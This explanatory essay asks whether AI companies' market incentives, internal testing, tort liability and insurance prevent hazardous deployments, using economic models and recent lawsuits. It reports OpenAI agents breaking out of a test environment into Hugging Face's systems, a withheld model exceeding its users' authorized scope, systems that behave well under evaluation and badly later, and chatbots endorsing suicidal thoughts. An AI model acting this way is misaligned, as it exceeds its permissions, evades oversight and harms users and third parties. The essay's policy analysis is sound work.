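# Can AI companies' incentives and routine testing be relied on to prevent hazardous deployments?

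## What does it mean to rely on AI companies and their own tests?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. In the United States, where these companies have their headquarters, no federal agency has to approve a frontier model before customers can use it. The company tests its own model, judges the results and decides whether to release it to customers or the public. OpenAI acknowledges in a policy statement that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks".

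Here, a hazardous AI system is one whose use, misuse or own behaviour could cause serious harm to users or third parties. Many people in industry and government trust companies to keep such systems off the market without being forced to. They reason that harmful products lose customers and attract lawsuits, and that a company that tests its model will find the danger and fix it. People reason the same way about kettles, usually without being harmed, but kettles also have to meet safety standards.

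### From training to release

A frontier model starts as a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an automatic procedure feeds the program a huge amount of text and adjusts the numbers until it predicts that text well. In a later stage, people and other AI systems grade the model's answers, and the procedure adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that were graded well. Companies use this stage to make the model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. No engineer specifies what the model will do in a given situation, so developers have to test it to find out what it can do.

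Routine testing takes several forms. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in software. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model behave harmfully. In limited trials, a few selected users use the model. The developer fixes what it can through more training or by adding filters around the model, and usually publishes a system card, a report on the tests, risks and safeguards. Several companies also have a frontier safety policy, which they write and interpret themselves. It sets out which dangers require which safeguards, or a halt.

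AI models begin to act on the world before their release, because companies first use them for their own programming and research. This is called internal deployment. Increasingly, the models work as agents. The law firm Dickinson Wright explains in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that an agent takes a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out, logging into apps, running code and sending emails, sometimes for hours with no human watching. In a staged release, a company widens access step by step while it watches for problems, and it can narrow access again, but it can't do so once it has published the model's parameters for anyone to download.

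Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, sorts the human choices behind an AI system into layers. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, which summarises his paper, the layers run from the system's objective and training, through deployment and the user's instructions, to care after deployment. The developer controls the early layers. Other businesses often decide where the system operates and what permissions it has, and users decide what to ask of it. So testing a model before release partly means predicting how these businesses and users will use it.

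### Accident, misuse and misalignment

Harm from an AI system can arise in different ways, and the case for trusting companies is stronger for some than for others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, distinguish them in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

In an accident, the system fails without anyone intending harm. An example would be an agent that controls almost every consumer device, misbehaves, and destroys data on a huge scale. Misuse requires a person with bad intentions. For instance, Anthropic said it had disrupted an Iran-linked actor who tried to get targeting recommendations against American naval forces from its model Claude, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

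Misalignment, the least familiar of these, occurs when a system works as designed or commanded, but the design or command failed to capture what people wanted, so the system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and ignores traffic laws on the way. A real case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents took a shortcut on a hard problem by breaking out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Dickinson Wright quotes OpenAI as attributing the incident to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

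Accidents are the risk a company is most likely to discover, because they tend to happen when people use the product for its ordinary purpose. Misuse is harder to detect. A persuasive email could be marketing or phishing, and the model that writes it has no information about which. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences must lie outside the model, in email filters, browser protections and checks on people who order biological materials. A developer could therefore test honestly how well its model writes emails and learn very little about the danger. A misaligned system might also behave well during evaluation and badly later. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. They also expect a badly flawed system to fail in minor roles before anyone gives it an important one.

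### What the proponents claim

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, expressed the trusting view in a 2023 Twitter discussion, which *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* reproduces. He compared debating the safety of AI systems that nobody had yet designed to debating the sex of angels. The worst that could happen, he wrote, was that engineers would find no good way to make such systems safe "and we won't deploy them".

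He explained his confidence in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the same year. He argued that fearing someone will switch on a superintelligent system and immediately lose control of it is like supposing that the engineers of 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests and put a thousand people on board. Airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning, and he expected AI to become safe the same way. TIME's editors inserted a note here saying that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error that led to today's aviation safety.

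With the note, the comparison still holds but supports a different conclusion. Engineers did test their jets, some jets crashed anyway, and investigators learned from the wreckage. That method works when a failure kills a planeload of people at most and leaves evidence behind. LeCun's own account of how technologies mature, also from Twitter, includes a phase of this kind. Developers build a prototype, run a small trial, deploy it on a limited scale, fix problems, and then deploy it more widely, at which point governments set safety standards. Even the most trusting version of the view therefore includes government regulation, though it comes late.

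LeCun also had a technical reason. He expected future systems to have built-in objectives that would prevent them from producing output that broke the rules, and he thought writing those rules would be somewhat like writing laws for people. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, he called it a very strong assumption that people would be smart enough to build superintelligent machines but too stupid to give them good objectives. He may be right, but he was talking about a design that he expected to replace language models, which he described to TIME as an "off-ramp" from the road to real intelligence. The frontier models of 2026 still descend from those language models, so his argument about built-in rules does not cover them. Only his claim that nobody would deploy a system they could not make safe applies to them.

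Narayanan and Kapoor write that developers and the businesses that deploy AI should bear the primary responsibility for preventing accidents, and that in many cases "market forces will provide an adequate incentive", with safety regulation to fill any gaps. They take the need for regulation seriously. They say races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common in the history of industry, and even in self-driving cars, their favourable example, they give some of the credit to regulators who could revoke a licence. They also list ways their optimism could turn out wrong. The rewards of AI might be so large that competition overrides the usual caution. A careless company might eventually go bankrupt, but be so big that "it might take down civilization with it". Or an agent might escape from an obscure business and copy itself. They class that last possibility as misalignment, and they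 consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI and cryptocurrency czar until May 2026 and still co-chairs his council of science advisers, wants the companies to manage the risks themselves. In August 2026 he attacked the idea of any AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. He wrote that it would make companies wait for approval of their models and handicap the United States against China. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, answered that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars, and that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

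A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. Sacks replied, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that "it is on them to make their products safe", and added, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sacks wants product liability, the duty to pay for the damage a product does, to discipline the companies. But he would accept some transparency and audit standards if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies, according to 凤凰网科技's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report.

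Others share this position. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) describes how founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week in October welcomed the White House's hands-off approach. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but denies that this is an argument against regulation, since somebody still has to write the liability laws or work out how the old ones apply.

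LeCun predicts that companies will not deploy what they cannot make safe. Narayanan and Kapoor make a weaker prediction, with exceptions. Sacks instead gives an instruction, "Don't do it." A reader can agree with him entirely about what companies owe the public without knowing whether companies will meet that obligation.

### The three steps

Relying on AI companies and their own tests works only if the tests reveal the danger, the company then withholds the system or repairs it before deploying it, and doing so prevents the harm.

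AI companies sometimes withhold a model because of safety concerns. In September 2026, OpenAI decided against releasing a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. CBS News reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope its users had authorized. She also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding what she called laziness, the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. The new model was less lazy than its predecessors, so OpenAI held it back even though it had improved in a way customers want. This is evidence that companies' incentives and testing can be relied on to prevent hazardous deployments, but it can't show how often they do, because companies don't announce the hazardous models that their tests miss.

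A little arithmetic helps here. Let d be the share of hazardous systems whose danger the tests reveal, and h the share of those revealed systems that companies then withhold. Companies hold back a fraction d × h of all hazardous systems and release the rest:

released share = 1 − dh

Suppose that tests catch 90% of hazardous systems and companies withhold 90% of those caught. Companies then release 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, or 19%, of the hazardous systems. Out of a hundred, tests miss ten, which companies release unknowingly. Of the ninety that tests catch, companies withhold eighty-one and knowingly release nine. The 90% figures are illustrative and describe no actual company, but two rates that each sound reassuring can still let a substantial share of hazardous systems through. Improving only one of them helps only up to a point. If tests caught 99% of hazardous systems and companies still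 withheld 90% of those, companies would release nearly 11%, and even with perfect tests they would release 10%.

How bad a 19% miss rate is depends on how many hazardous systems there are and how much damage each can do. Stopping about four in five is decent performance when the harm is on the scale of a faulty kettle. If a single release is enough to cause the harm, the relevant number is the chance that at least one system gets through. With three hazardous systems, that chance is 1 − 0.81³, or about 47%, if the cases are independent.

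Taken literally, LeCun's remark that the worst outcome is non-deployment implies that d and h are both 100%. One of the readers who noticed this in 2023, replying in the discussion of *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, thought the real dispute was about "how much warning we get in advance" (roughly d) and how reliably an institution like Meta would stop if it found no way to make AI safe (roughly h). The reader guessed that warning was the more important question for technical experts to debate, and distinguished two claims that are often confused, "we will see the threat and stop" and "there is no threat". Anyone who believes the first claim has good reason to want better measurement of the danger and institutions that can slow down.

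The two shares also affect each other. A company decides how hard to look for hazards in its own product, so weak incentives to hold it back can lower d as well as h.

The formula counts releases but doesn't measure whether withholding a system prevents the harm. A competitor may release an equivalent system, or the withheld system may do damage while the company is using it internally. OpenAI says that a research model it used only internally was the main driver of the Hugging Face break-in. If withholding fails to prevent the harm for even one in ten of the eighty-one withheld systems, about eight more must be added to the nineteen that are released.

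## When does it pay a company to make its product safe?

A company that finds a danger in its product can pay to fix it or sell the product as it is and accept the consequences. If it cares only about money, its choice depends on how much of the harm will cost it money. The most familiar cost is lost customers. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that firms often make their products safer even where injured customers can't sue, because sales may fall if the products hurt people. They think market forces and regulation already do so much to make many widely sold products safer that lawsuits aren't worth their expense, but they make an exception for products where those pressures are weak. Companies sell frontier models widely, but whether the pressures are strong depends on the kind of harm.

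### Why a good name is worth money

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep a company honest if no court enforced its promises and its managers placed no value on honesty. Their answer is repeat business. Suppose a company charges for high quality. It could cheat by making the cheapest version that buyers can't tell apart before they buy, and for one period it would earn more. Klein and Leffler assume that every buyer then hears about it and never trusts the company's promises again. So the company compares one period of cheating profit, C, with an endless run of honest profits, Q per period. With an interest rate of r per period, honesty pays if

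C / Q < (1 + r) / r

At an interest rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 21. The company stays honest unless it can earn more than 21 times its usual profit by cheating once.

This works only if Q is above zero. In a perfectly competitive market the price only just covers the cost, so honest trade earns nothing extra and any gain from cheating is worth taking, even though every buyer will find out. Buyers therefore have to pay somewhat more than quality costs to produce, so that the company has something to lose. Klein and Leffler think many people pay this extra amount without knowing the theory. In the late 1970s, unbranded products had 7% of the American market for ordinary aspirin but only 1% of the market for children's aspirin. Some people who said all aspirin was alike apparently still bought a known brand for their children.

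AI developers seem to have a strong financial incentive to make their products safe. The formula uses the interest rate per purchase, and AI customers often pay monthly. An annual rate of 5% is about 0.4% a month, which raises the limit from 21 to nearly 250. Klein and Leffler add that a company with many products risks its whole reputation on each one, as long as disappointed buyers avoid the entire range. A developer that puts the same model into its chatbot, programming tool and business software is in that position. It has also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and would struggle to recover that money if customers stopped trusting it.

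Business buyers strengthen the effect because they have to answer to their own customers for a model's mistakes. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra fits this mechanism well. An agent that goes beyond what its user has authorized is a problem for paying customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to withhold the model.

The same formula shows when a company's reputation stops protecting anyone. A company that doubts it will survive, or needs one big success to do so, cares less about future sales, which has the same effect as a higher interest rate. At a rate of 50% per period, the limit falls from 21 to 3. Klein and Leffler also expect the mechanism to fail when a cheating company can expand its sales enormously at almost no extra cost, as with printing money. Software is similar because extra copies cost very little, although a frontier model uses expensive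 computing power for every customer it serves.

### What buyers would have to know

Klein and Leffler assume that buyers have perfect information about any company that has cheated. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the second-hand car market to examine what happens when buyers can't judge quality. In his example, the cars' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

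But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 want to sell. The average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the best of the remaining cars leave the market each time. In the end no cars are sold, even though every sale would have made both the buyer and the seller better off.

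Real markets seldom collapse completely, and a milder effect matters more for safety. If buyers judge a product by the average of its kind, a seller who improves its own product raises the reputation of the whole group and collects little of the benefit. Akerlof lists some remedies, including guarantees, brand names and the licensing of doctors. A brand name lets buyers punish a seller by shopping elsewhere, the same mechanism Klein and Leffler describe, but only if they notice that something is wrong.

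Users of an AI model notice some faults quickly. A lawyer who cites a court case that a chatbot invented will probably learn of the error from the judge. But the same lawyer has no way of knowing whether the chatbot would help somebody else make a pathogen, and no reason to ask it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how a model did on their internal tests. Developers keep much of this to themselves, so customers usually have to guess which of two models is safer, even though they can easily see which writes better code.

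Buyers also have to know whose product did the damage. Klein and Leffler assume that they do, and note in a footnote that otherwise a company that lowers its quality bears only part of the industry's loss in future sales, while its competitors bear the rest. The victim of a phishing email can't tell which model wrote it, and so can't blame a particular developer. Even when people know which model was involved, the developer may share the blame with other businesses and users. Bengio and colleagues conclude that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, comes late or is hard to trace.

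Finally, the people harmed have to be able to punish the company. When an activity harms people other than those who decide on it, economists call that harm an externality. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. The person in the picture suffers but may have no subscription to cancel. Customer pressure here works against safety, because the person who ordered the picture got what they paid for and may leave for a less careful competitor if the developer makes its system safer.

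People who are harmed by a product they don't use can still hurt the company by going to the newspapers, a court or a politician. Some customers will also leave a company whose product hurts other people. So the developer usually pays for part of the harm. Bengio and colleagues say that companies may not have enough incentive to reduce such harms, but they don't estimate the shortfall. A simple model shows how much the size of the developer's share matters.

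### How much safety a company buys

Suppose that a company can spend x on safety before it sells a product. The more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm worth H. The company expects to pay for a fraction s of that harm, its borne share, through lost customers, fines, court damages or anything else. It chooses x to minimise its own expected cost:

x + p(x)sH

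Society as a whole pays for all of the harm, whoever suffers it, and would want x to minimise

x + p(x)H

The two expressions are the same when s = 1, which is the standard benchmark in the economics of accidents. Shavell explains in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* that when firms must pay damages equal to the harm they do to strangers, they will in principle take appropriate care. Their prices will also reflect the full cost of what they make, so customers won't buy too much of a dangerous product.

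To see what happens at lower values of s, let the harm be $1,000 million and the accident probability be

p(x) = 0.1e^(−x/10)

where x is in millions of dollars. With no spending, the risk is 10%. The first million lowers it to about 9%, which prevents roughly $9.5 million of expected harm, and each further million achieves a little less. A company that bears all the harm keeps spending until another million would prevent only a million dollars of harm. It gets there at about $23 million, when the risk is down to 1%.

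A company that bears a fifth of the harm makes the same calculation but counts only a fifth of the benefit. It stops spending at about $7 million, which leaves a 5% risk. A company that bears a tenth of the harm would save only $0.95 million from its first $1 million of spending, so it spends nothing.

| Borne share s | Safety spending | Accident risk | Expected harm | Company's part of the harm | Total cost to society |
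|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $23.0m | 1% | $10m | $10m | $33.0m |
| 0.5 | $16.1m | 2% | $20m | $10m | $36.1m |
| 0.2 | $6.9m | 5% | $50m | $10m | $56.9m |
| 0.1 or less | $0 | 10% | $100m | $10m or less | $100m |

The numbers and the shape of the curve are invented. If the first million spent did more good, a company with s = 0.1 would still spend something. But in this kind of model, lowering the share a company bears never increases its safety spending, and usually reduces it.

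Halving the borne share from 1 to 0.5 doubles the risk but raises the total cost to society by only about $3 million. So people who trust market incentives don't need to show that companies pay for all the harm they do. For an ordinary product, half might be enough. Most of the increase in cost comes at the bottom of the table.

The company bears $10 million of the expected harm in each of the first three rows. Its managers could compare their expected losses with those of a much safer competitor and see no difference, because other people bear all of the additional harm.

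The model also covers the decision to withhold a product. Suppose the company has done all the fixing it wants to do at s = 0.2, and a 5% risk remains. Releasing the product would then cause expected losses of $50 million, of which the company would bear $10 million. If the company expects to earn $30 million from the release, it will go ahead. But society would be better off without the product unless customers gain at least $20 million more than they pay. Better testing alone wouldn't change the company's decision, because the managers in this example already know the risk exactly and calculate correctly.

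For an AI developer, a large part of x may be time. Testing for another month means losing a month of sales, and if competitors are close behind, the delay may cost far more than the testers' wages.

### When one company trains the model and others sell it

Many businesses build their products on a model rented from a developer, so more than one company can spend money on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much each would spend. His example is competing travel agencies that use a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. In the basic version of Tsoy's economic model, the developer, whom he calls the provider, loses no reputation and owes no damages. It earns its money from the agencies' access fees.

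The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then bargains separately with the provider over the fee. Next, each agency decides how much safety training to add using its own data, which suits its work better than the provider's data. Finally, the agencies compete by choosing how much to sell. Everyone anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy solves the game backwards from the last one.

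Accidents add to an agency's cost for every booking it handles. Tsoy writes the total cost per unit as

a + b/n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety data behind that agency's chatbot and β measures how quickly the model learns from it. The term a covers costs that more data can't reduce, and b sets the size of the costs that it can. As in the previous example, each additional dollar of safety does less good than the one before.

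Competition gives the agencies a reason to spend more on safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, and some of those sales come from its competitors. A single owner of all the agencies would spend less on safety, because it would gain nothing from sales that one agency took from another. In Tsoy's formulas, with five agencies, β = 1 and services halfway between unrelated and identical, each agency aims for a level of safety about 50% above the level that would maximise the industry's joint profit.

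But more competitors don't necessarily mean more safety, because they also divide the market. An agency with fewer customers gains less from making each booking a little cheaper. If the number of agencies rises from two to ten in the same example, the safety level each one aims for falls by a third. Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than they would if they could all agree on a lower level, but thin profits make any safety improvement worth less to them.

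The provider has a reason to invest in safety, because its work helps every agency at once and the agencies will pay more for a safer model. But it gets back only part of what they save. If each agency pays a flat subscription and the two sides have equal bargaining power, the provider receives half of the savings and pays the whole cost of producing them. If its data also transfer moderately well to the agencies' work (ρ = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation), it does only about a quarter of the safety training that would maximise everyone's joint profit.

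If the provider does less safety work, the agencies make up the difference as long as they add safety training of their own. The final chatbot is then as safe as before but costs more to produce. Total safety can fall short when the best plan would have the provider do so much that the agencies needed to add nothing. The agencies would be better off jointly paying the provider for more safety work, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has already chosen how much to do.

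These results hold under some changes to the assumptions. Tsoy argues that having several providers would lower fees but leave safety levels the same, as long as switching providers is difficult. If a regulator moves part of the agencies' existing accident costs to the provider, safety spending stays the same, because the provider adds those costs to its fees. But a new penalty for the provider, on top of what the agencies already pay, usually raises safety spending if more training can prevent most of the accidents.

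Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model and considers only smaller errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer as developers add training data. He also assumes that companies base their safety spending only on the accident costs that reach one of them. If a chatbot helped a criminal shut down a city's power supply, the blackout would affect safety spending only through the fines, lost business and other costs that fell on the provider or an agency. His fairly encouraging result therefore covers only how companies in a supply chain react to the harm they pay for, which could be a very small share of the harm from a catastrophe.

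### Would anyone release a system that could kill them?

One might object that even if a company doesn't care about a stranger's losses, its executives would refuse to release an AI system that might kill everyone, because they would die too.

Katja Grace disagrees in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), a short analysis for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. She argues that people with normal values could knowingly deploy a system that might cause human extinction. It would be enough that extinction was a risk rather than a certainty, that they gained something from the system, and that they valued humanity's survival, but not enormously more than everything else in their lives.

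In her main example, somebody has to decide whether to deploy the largest AI model yet or try to call off the project. They believe that models will become a threat to humanity at some unknown size, and they think there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. They care a lot about the future of humanity, but less than ten times as much as they care about their career, which would be badly damaged by calling off the project.

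With those numbers, continuing is clearly the better choice for someone whose career would end if they called off the project. A 1% chance of losing something worth ten careers is an expected loss of a tenth of a career. Stopping would make sense to them only if they valued the future of humanity at more than a hundred careers. Many people would say they do, but Grace doubts whether they act that way, noting that people rarely send large parts of their wealth to poorer strangers who would benefit more from it.

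In another of her examples, an AI lawyer costs $100 and a human lawyer costs $10,000. The customer believes that systems like the AI lawyer are gradually taking power away from humanity, and cares a great deal about this. But one more client makes almost no difference to that outcome, and the human lawyer costs $9,900 more. Customers who fully understand the danger could therefore keep buying the product, so informed customers may not be enough to keep companies safe.

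The objection that executives would die too somewhat weakens the example of the 1% risk, because the calculation should include the lives of the executive and their family, which may be worth many careers. A larger risk also strengthens the reason to stop. At a 50% risk, an executive who would lose a whole career by stopping should still stop if they value survival more than two careers. LeCun's prediction that engineers won't deploy what they can't make safe is therefore quite believable for a system that its makers expect to kill them.

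The argument that executives will be careful because they don't want to die is much less convincing when the risk is 1%, especially if colleagues disagree about whether the true figure is 5% or zero. People take dangerous jobs for money or adventure, and an executive's death is just as bad for them whether they die alone or with eight billion others. A 1% chance of human extinction means 80 million expected deaths, but an executive who thinks only of their own safety will treat it like a 1% chance of dying in a climbing accident.

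Delay and competition weaken the objection further. Grace expects that in many scenarios the catastrophe would come decades after the decisions that caused it, when today's executives might already be dead. An executive may also believe that somebody else will deploy a similar system if they don't. In that case, they would lose their career by refusing and still be in nearly the same danger.

Grace's argument shows that executives could take the risk without being evil or suicidal, but not that they would, and she offers no evidence about how real executives decide. Many people at a company might also object, and some may care about strangers more than her example allows.

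Most of the disasters people fear from AI would leave most executives alive. If a system had a 5% chance of causing an epidemic that killed a million people at random worldwide, the chance of it killing any particular executive would be about 1 in 160,000.

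## Do lawsuits and insurance make companies bear the cost of harm?

People who never bought an AI product may be able to sue its developer for harm, even though they have no subscription to cancel. A successful lawsuit makes the developer pay for harm that its customers would have ignored, which raises the developer's borne share, s. Most such suits fall under tort law, which covers injuries that don't involve a broken contract. Judges in the American states have developed tort rules case by case, and these rules apply to new technologies without new legislation.

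### Negligence, defects and dangerous activities

In a negligence case, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that AI developers already owe reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, including people who aren't their customers. Courts decide what was reasonable partly by looking at safety laws and industry practice.

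The threat of a negligence suit can make a company careful even if it never pays anything. Suppose courts demand the $23 million of safety spending that was best for society in the earlier example. A company that spends that much owes nothing if an accident happens anyway, while a company that spends less may have to pay for all the harm, so spending the money is cheaper. But $10 million of expected harm remains, and because the victims bear it, the company can ignore it when deciding whether to release the product.

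Under strict liability, the company would pay for that remaining harm too, however careful it had been. American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but judges rarely add to the list. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also thinks courts are unlikely to apply strict liability to AI if they see it as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

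Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, including those that are unsafely designed or lack a necessary warning. Its strictness varies by state. In design cases, many courts ask whether a reasonable, safer design was available, which is close to asking whether the company was negligent. AI developers face this kind of liability only where a court accepts that their software is a product.

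### When the company can't pay or nobody can prove the case

Companies pay for all the harm they do only if victims sue, win and collect the money. In his 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell explained why this often doesn't happen. The company may have too little money to pay for the harm. Victims may not bother to sue if the harm is spread over many people. They may also be unable to prove who caused it.

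Let H be the harm, W the company's worth and q the chance that a court holds it liable. Counting only what lawsuits cost the company, its borne share is

s = q × min(H, W)/H

where min(H, W) is the smaller of H and W. Take a company worth $1 trillion, with q = 0.5. If it does $10 billion of harm, it can pay the full amount, so s is 50%. If it does $10 trillion of harm, it can pay only a tenth, and s falls to 5%. In the earlier example, a company with such a small share spent nothing on safety. Harm on this scale has happened before, though not from AI: Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

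Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it owes. Such a company has no financial reason to reduce the harm from a disaster from $20 trillion to $10 trillion, because it would lose everything it has either way. An AI company's market value may also overstate what it could pay. Much of that value comes from profits that investors expect, and those expectations could collapse as soon as the company caused a catastrophe.

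The chance q can be low even for smaller harms. Someone whose bank password was stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. If victims have an 80% chance of discovering that AI was involved, an 80% chance of then identifying the developer, and an 80% chance of then winning in court, q is only about 51%. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that cases can take years or decades. If a company discounts future costs at 10% a year, a dollar of damages due in ten years counts as about 39 cents today, unless the court adds interest.

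Nobody could sue after human extinction or a disaster that permanently stopped the courts from working, so q would be zero.

### An oil spill and a nuclear accident

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and started an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Federal law made BP pay for the clean-up but capped its liability for economic and environmental damage at $75 million, with exceptions for gross negligence and for breaches of federal safety rules. BP waived the cap, and by 2018 it estimated its total bill, including the clean-up, compensation and penalties, at about $65 billion.

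BP could pay because it was worth around $180 billion before the accident, had oil fields to sell, and could spread payments over many years under its settlement with the federal and state governments. A small drilling company would have gone bankrupt. So a company can pay far more than a legal cap suggests, but only if it has the money. The case is weaker evidence that the prospect of paying prevents disasters, because BP had plenty to lose from a blowout and a federal judge still found in 2014 that it had been grossly negligent.

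Companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors if one accident could ruin them, so Congress capped what they would owe for an accident in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators now must carry about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Congress would have to decide how to cover anything above that.

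Victims of a serious nuclear accident don't have to prove negligence, so q could be close to 1. But the industry's payments under the scheme would cover about 8% of the harm from an American accident as expensive as the Fukushima disaster, whose cost the Japanese government estimated in 2016 at roughly $190 billion. Congress also requires operators to have a licence from a federal regulator, which can shut them down, so it doesn't rely on those payments to keep reactors safe.

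### The lawsuits against AI companies

Many of the first injury suits against AI companies concern harm to chatbot users. These cases avoid some of the usual problems, because chat logs can show which product was involved and what it wrote, and the developer can usually afford the damages. It is still hard to prove that a conversation caused a death.

An early case concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after using a chatbot made by Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle that case and several others on undisclosed terms. Other developers therefore did not learn how a jury would have decided or what the settlement cost. Most tort claims end in settlements, which is one reason van der Merwe and colleagues expect the law on AI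 to develop slowly.

OpenAI faces many more suits. In February 2026, a California judge agreed to coordinate twelve of them but paused the cases until they had a trial judge (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In April, OpenAI failed to stop a separate federal suit over a murder-suicide (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

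*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts thirteen more complaints filed on two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. A company could avoid some of this liability by making its products safer, but also by claiming less about their safety.

Developers are harder to hold responsible for what a user does to someone else. After a gunman killed people at Florida State University in 2025, victims' families and survivors sued OpenAI over his use of ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in late November that the company was still asking the court to dismiss the suits (*OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims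 Still Fail*).

Courts often excuse a company from paying for misuse it couldn't have foreseen. AI companies may find this defence hard to use, since many have publicly warned that people could misuse their models. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from suits over foreseeable misuse, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states could split over AI in the same way.

It is also unsettled whether software counts as a product under liability law. In 2024, the most common answer in the few relevant cases was that it doesn't unless it is part of a physical object. The judge in the Character.AI case was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but other courts don't have to follow her. In October, Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that OpenAI had argued in the Florida State cases that ChatGPT can't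 be considered a product. In the European Union, a new directive explicitly includes software in product liability from December 2026.

### Claims from the agent break-ins

van der Merwe and colleagues imagined in 2024 that a company's researchers would ask a model to write a computer worm, which would then escape the test environment and damage machines around the world. They thought that the company could plausibly be liable for carelessness. Two years later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident.

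According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California calls OpenAI's practices a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from them. If OpenAI were certain to lose whatever it gained by cutting corners, it would have no financial reason to do so, even if nobody could measure the harm. But if courts took those gains only half the time, cutting corners would still be profitable on average.

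Bonta is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). He refers to 80 known incidents (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If each incident counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If a court instead counted each person OpenAI had misled about safety as a violation, a million people would bring the total to $2.5 billion. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

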